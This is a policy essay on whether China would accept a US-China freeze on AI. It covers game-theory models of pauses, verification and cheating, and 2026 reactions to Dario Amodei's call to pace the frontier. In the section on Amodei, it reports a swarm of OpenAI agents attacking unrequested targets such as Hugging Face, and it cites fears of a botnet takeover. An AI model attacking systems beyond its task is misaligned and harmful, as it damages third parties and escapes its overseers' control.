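The terms of the pause would matter most if China were still behind in 2035. China could catch up if the pause let it keep developing AI to the level of top experts, but it would stay behind the United States for five years if everyone had to stop where they were when the pause began.

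Plan A would restrict China less at the start than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, which would stop Chinese labs from training at their present scale. But six more years of development would bring both countries much closer to superintelligence before they paused. A Chinese leader who took the danger seriously might therefore prefer the earlier limit, even if it left China further behind the United States.

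The restart in 2040 would be risky for China too. Even if both countries had equally capable models by then, the one with more compute could soon pull ahead again. Equal capability in 2035 would be worth much more to China if the agreement also limited chips.

### Where the comparison with warheads fails

A stolen AI model would be more immediately usable than a stolen bomb design. If Chinese spies stole the weights of an American model (the numbers that training produces), China would have the model itself and could copy it as often as it liked, though it would still need chips to run the copies. A country that steals a bomb design still has to produce the plutonium or enriched uranium for each bomb it builds. CNAS (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, lists industrial espionage, distillation and access to chips as ways for China to close the gap.

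The United States therefore partly controls how fast China advances in AI. Chinese labs have less to learn from when American labs hold back new models, whereas Chinese factories can keep building warheads at the same pace if the United States stops. ChinaTalk reasons that if following the United States gains China about six months, and American labs held each model back six months longer, the gap between the best models on each side might hardly change. Holding models back would slow China less if its labs depend less on diffusion than IFP thinks.

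In nuclear talks, China worried that inspectors would learn too much about its small arsenal. In AI, the United States has more to lose from openness about research, because its labs know things that Chinese labs want to know, and that knowledge could spread to them. Plan A's transparency would therefore be a real concession by Washington, and American companies would probably fight it.

A lead in AI might also compound, because more capable AI can speed up AI research, whereas having more warheads doesn't make the next one easier to build. In Gan's scenario, research at 1 on the capability index is ten times as fast as at 0 with the same compute, so the leader takes about 15 months to cover the first half and three to cover the second. A lab following the same path six months later would be 0.06 behind when the leader was at 0 and 0.71 behind, about 12 times as far, when the leader reached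 1.

These numbers describe a scenario, and Epoch AI's data to 2025 show no clear sign of such compounding yet, since Chinese models have generally stayed within about a year of the American ones. If it did start, the date of a freeze would matter far more than it does with warheads, whose numbers change by at most a few hundred a year. Agreeing a freeze a year later might fix in place a very large difference in capability instead of a small one.

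Finally, compute can grow during a pause. Gan assumes it doubles every six months, which would multiply it by about 1,000 over Plan A's five years. Few people would expect that pace to last so long, but even much slower growth would let a country that broke the agreement or waited for it to end advance faster than before the pause. Nuclear arms control has a weaker version of this problem, because the United States can move stored warheads onto its missiles, but that reserve is limited and fairly well known. An agreement could also freeze compute, which would make China less afraid of being left behind when the pause ended but require it to accept the American lead in chips until then.

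## When a trailing state should prefer a freeze to a race

A trailing state weighing a freeze has to compare staying behind with racing. If it races, it might catch up, but it might also fall much further behind or suffer a catastrophe along with everyone else. Several researchers have modelled this choice for AI with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do. Their models differ on whether a state that is further behind is more or less likely to accept a limit.

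### An invented example

Suppose a trailing state values parity with the leader at 100, a freeze at its present distance at 60, falling far behind at 20 and a catastrophe at 0. These numbers are invented. If q is the state's chance of catching up in a race, and r is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, then

value of racing = (1 − r) × [100q + 20(1 − q)]

The state should accept the freeze if this comes to less than 60.

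| Chance of catching up | Risk of catastrophe | Value of racing | Value of the freeze | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 68 | 60 | Race |
| 60% | 15% | 57.8 | 60 | Freeze |
| 40% | 0% | 52 | 60 | Freeze |

With no risk of catastrophe, the state should freeze whenever its chance of catching up is below 50%. With a 60% chance, it should freeze once the risk passes about 12%. Even a state certain to catch up should freeze if the risk is above 40%.

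The freeze is worth 60 only if both countries obey it and it removes all risk of catastrophe. If a 5% risk remained, the freeze would be worth 57, and the state in the second row would prefer to race. It would also race if its leaders found inferiority so humiliating that they valued the freeze at only 50. A common ceiling at the leader's level could be worth much more than a freeze. If the state had an 80% chance of reaching the ceiling and otherwise stayed as far behind as it is now, the agreement would be worth 92, more than any of the races in the table.

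Stopping alone would be worse for the trailing state than either a freeze or a race. If the leader raced on and the 15% risk remained, the trailing state's expected value would be only 17.

### Why warheads and AI may give different answers

On warheads, China in 2020 was roughly in the position described in the first row. It was already building up while the American stockpile hardly changed, so it could expect to get much closer to the American total. Building more warheads also carried a limited risk of catastrophe. An arms race can make war more likely, but a stored warhead does no harm until somebody decides to use it or an accident sets it off.

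People who want a freeze on AI fear that humans could lose control of the technology, a catastrophe that would threaten both countries whichever of them built it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add the danger of war. They expect a race to encourage governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, which might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. A Chinese leader who accepted both arguments would be in the second row of the table or beyond it.

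A freeze also stops the leader from pulling away. In the first row, the state gives up a 60% chance of gaining the 40 points between its present position and parity, an expected loss of 24 points. But it also avoids a 40% chance of dropping 40 points to being far behind, an expected gain of 16 points. For warheads in 2020, that gain was close to zero because the United States was not adding any. In AI the leader is moving fast, and its lead could compound if AI speeds up AI research. China would then gain more from stopping the United States than it would lose by stopping itself.

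This argument is weaker to the extent that American progress also speeds up Chinese progress through diffusion. It also assumes that the freeze covers chips, since otherwise the leader could pull away as soon as the pause ended.

Beijing would also have to estimate its chances of catching up, which is harder for AI than for warheads. As Rendall and colleagues point out, AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and tests of its capabilities are often inaccurate. Both governments could easily be optimistic. If Beijing thought it had a 60% chance of catching up and Washington thought it had a 90% chance of staying ahead, at least one of them would be wrong, but both might refuse a freeze.

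### A leader that pauses and a laggard that races

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. They model two states that each choose once, at the same time, whether to race or to pause. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, with ruinous results for both states, while a winner that paused has no such risk. They chose 15% after looking at surveys of AI researchers, in which the median estimate for human extinction is often around 5% but many respondents see at least a 10% chance of some very bad outcome.

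A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat somewhere between 0 and 1, depending on how much the winner takes. The cost of a catastrophe, C, can be greater than 1. Roussel and colleagues find four possible "worlds":

- In Safe Harmony, both states pause because a catastrophe would cost more than either could gain by racing.
- In Preemption, both race because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
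- In Trust, each prefers to pause if the other does, but will race if the other races.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races.

Subversion is the one that most concerns a trailing state. A laggard will join a leader that pauses only if

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and s is the 85% chance that racing ends safely. P is the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. B measures how much speed a state gains by racing while the other pauses, and it is smaller when nobody is sure what superintelligence requires.

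When the winner takes everything (W = 1) and there is little uncertainty (B = 1.5), two states at parity (P = 50%) will each pause alongside the other if C, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of victory, is at least 1.6. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning, the laggard's threshold rises to 3.7. The leader's threshold falls, and once C reaches about 1 it will pause even if the laggard races. For any C between 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to 33%, and the laggard has so little to lose if it stays behind that the extra danger seems worth it.

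Gan, whose model of diffusion the last section used, finds a similar temptation in his simulations. In his scenario, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% if both pause for 12 months, and 29% if only the leader does. If only the leader paused, the follower would get nearly all the safety of a joint pause and could spend the year catching up. These figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other.

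But the pause in Roussel and colleagues' model is not much like a freeze, because one state still wins afterward and the leader's chance of winning is the same as if both had raced. A laggard with a 10% chance of winning therefore gains almost nothing from pausing except safety. It would gain more from a moratorium that lasted for decades or let it catch up first. The result is better evidence against a short pause followed by a restart than against freezes in general.

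They also argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control as damaging, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence is mostly expert statements, American opinion polls and new safety institutes, and little of it concerns China. If Washington became more worried and Beijing did not, the result could be Subversion. They list as limitations that both states in the model know the size of the gap and consider a catastrophe equally bad. They expect uncertainty about the gap to make a stable moratorium more likely.

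### How long a pause could hold

Gan asks whether two rivals that had agreed to pause would keep to it. In his scenario a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. It needs longer than its original lag because copying gets slower as the gap closes. If its own speed is constant, the time it needs is

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. A follower that relied only on its own research would close a six-month gap in six months. One that got about 80% of its speed from diffusion would take twice as long. The 12 months is an assumption that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, though, not a discovery.

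During the pause the gap in capability stays the same but compute keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later can catch up in less time. That time is the leader's response window, within which the leader must discover the programme and restart its own. As the window shrinks, monitoring has to detect such a programme faster.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Average detection time needed to deter cheating |
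|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

The last column depends on how much each country values each outcome. Gan sets cooperation at 2.5 for both countries, an open race at 1.0, and an advance that the other side fails to answer at 3.2. A country that waits while the other advances gets 0.6. Inspectors can deter cheating if their average detection time is no longer than the response window divided by 0.383, which is ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)]. At the start the window is 12 months, so the limit is 12 / 0.383, or 31 months. Detection can be this slow because a country that cheats has a lot to lose if it is caught in time.

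Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will spend at most that much on monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, this buys an average detection time of 18 months. That is enough to deter a secret advance only while the response window is at least 6.9 months, and the window drops below this at month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed for deterrence would cost more than the agreement is worth to either side.

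The agreement's end date changes a good deal with the assumptions. Halving the price of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, while doubling the price prevents any agreement from starting. The agreement lasts only until month 10.9 if a country needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a violation, or if compute doubles every three months instead of six.

Even the successful agreements might alarm a government, because at the minimum level of monitoring a country that cheated would have a 68% chance of getting away with it. The country complies because the 32% chance of being caught makes cheating worse on average than complying. Gan acknowledges that a government wanting better odds would need more monitoring. His figure for the cost of monitoring also leaves out the military secrets that inspectors might learn, a problem Coe and Vaynman studied.

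For Beijing, the more important window is the time China would have to respond to a secret American advance. In his main example, Gan assumes this window stays at 12 months throughout the pause. When he instead lets it shrink as compute grows, and assumes that 12 months of full-speed American progress would be decisive, the agreement lasts only until month 12.4.

Equal compute does not make the agreement easier to keep. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for an agreement to start at the assumed price. The last section suggested that China would be safer under a pause that also evened out chips, but that pause would give Washington less time to react to Chinese cheating, so Washington would have to demand better monitoring in return.

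### If the pause changes who ends up in control

A trailing state has good reason to reject one of Gan's assumptions, that a pause preserves each side's share of strategic control. In his main example both countries get half, whether they pause or race openly:

- cooperation: 0.9 × (1 + ½ × 4) − 0.2 = 2.5
- open race: 0.6 × (1 + ½ × 4) − 0.8 = 1.0

The 0.9 and 0.6 are the chances of avoiding catastrophe, 1 is the value of surviving, 4 is the value of full control, and the last number in each line is the cost of the programme. Beijing's fear of lock-in is that the fraction in the first line would be smaller than the one in the second.

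Suppose that a pause would leave the follower with 40% of control, while a race would still give it half. Cooperation would then be worth 2.14 to it, more than twice as much as racing. The follower would still want a pause if it could be sure that both sides would obey, but cheating would be more tempting and it would be willing to pay less for monitoring. By Gan's formulas, inspectors would have to detect cheating in 18 months on average from the start, but the follower would pay only for monitoring that takes 24, so no agreement could start. If the pause left the follower with 45%, an agreement could start but would last only about five months.

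So a state might like a freeze that left it behind, yet be unable to promise credibly that it would comply. Cheaper monitoring would help. At half the assumed cost, even the agreement that gave the follower 40% could last about 15 months. Gan also tests a case where the follower's share is smaller than the leader's but the same in a pause as in a race. If that share is 40%, the agreement ends before month 3.

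The follower's preference for a pause also depends on how dangerous a race is. Gan assumes a 40% risk of catastrophe if both countries advance and a 10% risk if both cooperate. He chose these figures to represent what governments might believe, and he says he has no evidence to guide the values he puts on survival and control.

More danger does not always make an agreement easier, either. When Gan replaces his chosen risks with those from his simulation, about 80% for a race and 2% for a long pause, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching the follower cheating. Its threat to restart is then not credible, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly and the threat more credible, so an agreement could hold from about month 6 to month 10. Although a 15% risk was enough to make a freeze attractive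 in the invented example, a much larger risk might make the same freeze hard to enforce.

The follower may also gain little by cheating. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the final level of capability first. Cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example to win concessions or sabotage the leader's programme.

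### Giving up one technology in return for another

The leader could also offer to share some of its knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models such a bargain. In the model, each state can fund research that may lead to a useful discovery but may also cause an accident that hurts both. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which would give its owner a lasting advantage and do lasting harm to the other state. Neither state knows in advance how much research transformative AI will take.

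Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks its promise, both return to racing permanently. The laggard gets steady progress without paying for research, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

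Whether both would accept depends on the gap and on how valuable ordinary advances are:

- If ordinary advances are worth little, a large enough gap prevents a race. The laggard either takes the bargain or gives up without one.
- If they are worth a moderate amount, a race may be avoidable only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.
- If they are worth a great deal, no gap prevents a race.

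In one of their numerical examples, the bargain works only when the gap is two discoveries. With a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. With a gap of three, the leader is so far ahead that it prefers to keep its knowledge to itself. The Goldilocks effect also requires high stakes, frequent discoveries and a low chance that any particular one is transformative. High stakes help by making a leader with a close rival willing to share. When they make losing less harmful in the same example, the bargain fails at every gap. They don't say how many months of AI research one discovery represents, so nobody can use the example to tell whether China is the right distance behind.

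Paying the laggard to stop racing often works less well than sharing knowledge with it. With payments alone, the gap would grow until the laggard was no longer a threat and the leader had no reason to keep paying. The laggard would foresee this and start racing before that point. The leader would foresee that and stop paying earlier, and so on back to the beginning. Sharing knowledge avoids this because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race.

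The bargain can sometimes hold even if the leader cannot tell whether the laggard is doing secret research. The laggard has little reason to cheat if transformative AI is probably far away or accidents would be very harmful. For other values in the model, the laggard would cheat, so the leader would refuse to share.

Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union at first wanted only to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but countries close to being able to build them demanded civilian nuclear technology in return, and the final 1968 text included it. Some studies have found that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons later, although one of them also found that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme.

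China would probably dislike this bargain more than a freeze, which would stop the United States too. Under this bargain, the United States would carry on and reach transformative AI first, and China would have to trust it with the result. Washington would be asking China, a recognised nuclear power, to accept a position in AI like that of a non-nuclear state.

The United States also has less to offer as long as Chinese labs can learn so much from American models without permission. It might have to close off more of that access before Beijing would make concessions to get it. A smaller exchange could still make a freeze more attractive. In Gan's main example, a promise by both countries to do the same amount of safety research during the pause extends the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

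### When both countries have reason to accelerate

RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries, so neither trails. Each chooses between a cautious pace and a faster one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. The first to build it gets A and the second gets B. If either country chose the faster pace, both also lose c because of the added danger.

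If x is a cautious country's chance of being first against a faster rival, both countries will accelerate whenever

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 30%. A country that accelerates against a cautious rival then gains 0.2 × 80, or 16. If the shared cost is below 16, each country accelerates whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If the cost is above 16, neither has a reason to leave an agreement to be cautious, but both could still race because each expects the other to.

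Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one succeeds. Caution is then easier to sustain if success is unlikely in any one round and cautious work brings greater benefits in the meantime. This suggests that an agreement is easier to reach while general AI still seems far away.

We can add a laggard to the basic model by changing the chances of being first. Suppose accelerating would raise a distant laggard's chance from 5% to 10% and a close one's from 40% to 60%. With the same A and B, the distant laggard would gain 4 and the close one 16. If the shared cost were 10, only the close one would accelerate against a cautious leader. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard also becomes more willing to cooperate as the gap grows, but in Roussel and colleagues' model it becomes less willing.

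The disagreement comes mainly from different assumptions about what happens when a state races and loses. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the danger takes full effect as soon as anyone accelerates, so a state with little hope of winning has little reason to create it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a reckless state causes a catastrophe only if it wins. A state far behind is unlikely to win, so it can race recklessly with little risk of causing one. The truth is probably somewhere in between. A weaker AI system is less likely to escape human control, but a state that comes second may still go on to build a dangerous one, a possibility that Roussel and colleagues acknowledge leaving out.

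Diffusion also shrinks the difference between A and B, because a country that can quickly copy the winner loses less by coming second. If B were 60 instead of 20 in the first example, accelerating would gain a country only 8. China would then have less reason to race, but also less to fear from the United States pulling ahead, and so less need for a freeze. Abraham and colleagues note that a second-mover advantage could change their results. They also warn that real countries may face different payoffs and judge the same risks differently.

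### Who decides for a state

All four models treat a country as one player with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues admit that this leaves out competing interests inside each state, such as an American party's wish to win the next presidential election. Gan does not model how companies and their governments affect each other's choices. An AI company might profit from a race that was bad for its country, and a government might agree to a freeze that its own army or laboratories then tried to evade.

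Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the models may also overstate what Beijing would give up in a freeze, because every trailing state in them wants the same prize as the leader. But people inside the Chinese state and its technology companies may want different things, and outsiders can see very little of how they settle their differences.

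Japan's experience with the Washington Naval Treaty shows why this matters. Katō Tomosaburō accepted its limits for the same reason as in the third row of the invented example, but the officers who found the limits humiliating eventually prevailed.

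## How Beijing and Washington have answered calls to slow AI

Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, called for slowing AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. Donald Trump responded on 13 September and the Chinese foreign ministry on 14 September.

### What Amodei asked for

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI companies were increasingly using AI to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he thought this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

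His plan, which he called "pacing the frontier", had three steps:

- Every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that they could check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

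This is much less than a freeze. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and thought even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

He also wanted the United States to stay ahead, writing that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backed restrictions on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. The Hong Kong news service etnet reports that he explained he did not want China to speed up while the United States slowed down. But he accepted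 that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

Anthropic wanted both export controls and coordination with China. In a post that set out two scenarios for 2028, it argued that the United States was most likely to succeed in engaging China on safety if it kept its advantage in compute. This is consistent with the invented example in the last section, where a state with a poor chance of catching up did better to accept a freeze. But the threat of falling behind gives China a reason to slow down only if it would gain something by doing so. In November Amodei still wanted Washington to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", so China could agree to everything Washington asked and still be short of chips.

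In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of "throttling" to get a mutual one. This resembles NATO's 1979 plan, which paired the threat of new missiles with an offer to negotiate them away. But the American chip controls are already in force, and nobody in the US government seems to have said what Beijing could do to have them lifted.

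### Beijing's reply and the Chinese commentators

Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, answered a question about the calls for a slowdown on 14 September. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should promote its "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). In Chinese he spoke of spreading "threat narratives", which is a little milder than "fear-mongering". He did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did.

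When Guo spoke, Beijing was dealing with an accusation from the American government as well as an essay by an American executive. The FBI and two other American agencies had just accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. ETV Bharat's *Beijing Hits Back At Anthropic CEO's Call To Curb China's AI Development* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said Washington was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry".

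The state newspaper Global Times was blunter than either ministry. In an editorial on 13 September, it called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China. Three days later, Qi quoted three Chinese experts on the American debate. Ma Jihua, who studies the telecoms industry, said that improving Chinese models had made American companies nervous and that they wanted to stop competitors from narrowing the gap. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, thought the talk of runaway AI gave companies a face-saving excuse for not yet having an overwhelming lead despite their huge investments. Zhou Mi, who works at a trade research academy, blamed an American habit of zero-sum thinking.

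These views come from two trade researchers and a telecoms analyst, none presented as an expert on AI safety. They are not government policy, though a state newspaper would probably not have printed them if Beijing objected. The argument is also too flexible, because the Global Times article treats both Amodei's wish to slow down and Washington's refusal to do so as ways of containing China. It is hard to see what an American could propose that would not also count as containment.

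Ma's one checkable prediction was that no company would slow down, because each wanted the others to do so while it kept going. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei was proposing laws, including speed limits on recursive self-improvement. That is more than Ma expected, though letting evaluators in is not the same as slowing down.

Other people in China, or writing for its state press, put more weight on shared dangers. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, called in an article for faster work on "a system for preventing and managing AI security risks". Zhou told the Global Times that no country could handle AI's challenges alone and that the major economies needed to coordinate. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Edemilson Paraná, 2026), published in the state magazine Beijing Review, described a security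 dilemma in which American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and China's progress then convinces Washington that it needs more restrictions. Paraná wanted the two countries to tell each other about incidents, discuss cyber risks and agree on where human control is indispensable.

None of the three called for a limit on how capable AI may become. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece published outside China, did call for a slowdown, checks against covert development and, eventually, an international body to enforce the rules. It cited as a precedent the November 2024 agreement between the US and China that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons. A slowdown would demand more than that agreement, which did not require either country to give up a capability it was racing to acquire.

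Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, described Beijing's difficulty more fairly than the Global Times did. She asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington kept restricting China's access to the compute needed for frontier AI. Amodei does not really answer this question in his essays.

### Washington's objections to a moratorium

Trump first responded that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins". He accepted that AI might need some guardrails but said negative forces were exaggerating the problem. On 15 September Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted to hold the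 companies accountable for what they built but thought it was important to stay ahead.

Johnson's objection assumes that China would carry on while the United States stopped. That is a good argument against stopping alone, but not against a joint halt that both sides could verify. Trump's remark goes further, because a president who wants to win the race has a reason to reject even a freeze that China would obey, unless he thinks the present lead is enough.

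He had not softened his position by November, when he said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, the word his administration now uses for AI in general. He called the technology "almost completely good", but added that "we have to be careful".

Bessent gave the fullest official account of what Washington did want from Beijing. He spoke in New York on 10 November, a week before travelling to China. In the remarks reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said that the two countries should have "no illusions about the differences" between them. He expected them to:

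- exchange methods for testing advanced models before release;
- warn each other directly about serious incidents;
- keep "human judgment firmly in command" of the technology.

All of this would leave both countries free to train larger models as fast as they liked. Testing before release might delay a model by weeks or months, but sharing testing methods would not oblige either side to hold back a model that did badly.

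Some American politicians want a halt. Late in November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, wrote that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. She was responding to an essay in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned against handing society over to AI. But she addressed her call to Congress and made no offer to China.

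Even supporters of pacing disagree about whether it is feasible. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast recorded soon after Amodei's essay, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. If he is right, a government that wanted to limit the rate of progress would struggle to define the limit for its own companies, let alone another country's.

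### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next exchange to be held by November. It also announced a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese government published almost the same text a day later, but called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and wrote "AI incidents" instead of "SI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text used "AI".

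Economic and trade officials discussed AI at preparatory talks in New York in mid-September, and the presidents announced the modest result before the end of the month. The announcement does not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or specify consequences for failing to report. These details would matter because an American lab that lost control of its AI agents might not want Beijing to know, and a Chinese lab might worry that a report would help the Americans judge its progress.

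The second result is less clear. On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that he also said AI should not authorise major military operations by itself. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

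The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting said that the two countries should prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but it did not mention military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Bessent may have been describing something Xi said in private, or he may have read a military commitment into a general sentence. Without a text, no one can hold Beijing to his version.

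If his version is accurate, it is broader but vaguer than the understanding Joe Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, which concerned only nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If approving the operation were enough, AI could choose every target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to decide faster than its enemies. American commanders presumably want the same. A strict rule would make that harder, which may be why the Chinese account left military systems out.

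Bessent told CNBC that American labs had to keep their lead. Washington had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent also said that Chinese firms had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they could still buy under licence, because they were trying to develop their own. If so, Beijing would concede little in return for more H200s, but it might concede more for access to better chips.

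Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. At the start of that month, neither government seemed to have announced anything further on AI.

### How this compares with the nuclear talks

Beijing has expressed a fear of lock-in over both nuclear arms and AI, but it presents that fear differently in each case. In 2020 Fu Cong, China's arms control chief, argued for staying out of arms control mainly on the grounds that China's arsenal was so small by comparison. On AI, Chinese state media stress how little China trails, with the Global Times citing a gap of 2.7%, and accuse the Americans of trying to stop it from catching up. If the gap were really that small, China would lose very little from a freeze at present capability. The complaint makes more sense if China is further behind than that, or if it expects to overtake the United States. A state that expects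 to gain ground soon has the most to lose from stopping, as China did with warheads in 2020.

Foreign ministry officials have not made the lock-in argument about AI, at least in their reply to Amodei. That argument came from the Global Times experts. In his two sentences, Guo complained about fear and confrontation, whereas Fu cited the difference in arsenals and said what would change his mind.

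China has been more willing to discuss risks than limits on both nuclear weapons and AI. It let nuclear talks with Washington lapse after one meeting in November 2023, and three years later agreed in Shenzhen to discuss nuclear risks without promising any cuts. It accepted the AI dialogue faster and has agreed to a channel for AI incidents, but it still avoids new commitments to give notice of missile launches. This may be because an AI incident on American computers could spread to Chinese ones within hours, so Beijing would want the warning, while notice of a missile launch mostly helps the other side. But Washington also wants to discuss AI risks rather than limits, so the pattern is weaker evidence about China on AI than on nuclear weapons.

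The distrust of American motives is very similar in both cases. Fu called the invitation to nuclear talks a trick to let Washington escape from New START, and Li called the warnings about AI a packaged story that protects the interests of capital. Fu had to infer a hidden purpose from American behaviour, whereas Amodei said openly that he wanted the United States to keep its lead. He could still have been sincere about the danger, because someone who believes both that AI may escape human control and that China should not be the country to build it would naturally make the proposal he made.

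Chinese strategists also doubt that the present warmth will last. The news site Minval Politika summarises a *Foreign Affairs* article describing an unspoken consensus in Beijing that American hostility will return when Trump leaves office, if not before. On this account, China wants to use his last two years to secure gains that would survive a worse relationship. An incident channel fits that plan because it requires little and a later president might keep it. A freeze lasting many years would depend on presidents whom Beijing expects to be hostile, and China would immediately bear the disadvantages of stopping.

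Washington does not appear ever to have offered Beijing a freeze on AI, which is the largest difference from nuclear arms control. It asked China to join nuclear arms control in 2019 and returned to the subject repeatedly, though it never published a number. On AI, it has asked for a dialogue and warnings about incidents. China's government has therefore not refused an AI freeze, and Guo's reply to a company executive does not show how Beijing would answer a draft from the American president.

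The leading country's interests probably explain much of this. A limit on warheads in 2020 would have stopped only China, whereas a freeze on AI would also stop the United States, which American officials think is winning.

### Whether Beijing wants an agreement in order to cheat

Some American opponents of AI agreements think Beijing would welcome one. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write that China has a "strong preference" for arms control on AI. They argue that Beijing "intends to cheat", knowing that American courts and agencies would make American companies comply while the Communist Party made sure Chinese companies did not. They also argue that China knows it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up.

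The Global Times argues the reverse, that a slowdown helps the leader. Both arguments can be right because they make different assumptions about compliance. A freeze would preserve the American lead if both countries obeyed it, but China would catch up if only the United States did. The disagreement is about whether Washington could detect Chinese cheating and respond in time.

Dodge and Hochberg offer no direct evidence of Beijing's intention. They cite no Chinese document, speech or intelligence finding for it, and the sentence has no footnote. What they offer is analogy:

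- China has taken the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations;
- Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars;
- the Soviet Union, and later Russia, had a very poor record of keeping arms control treaties.

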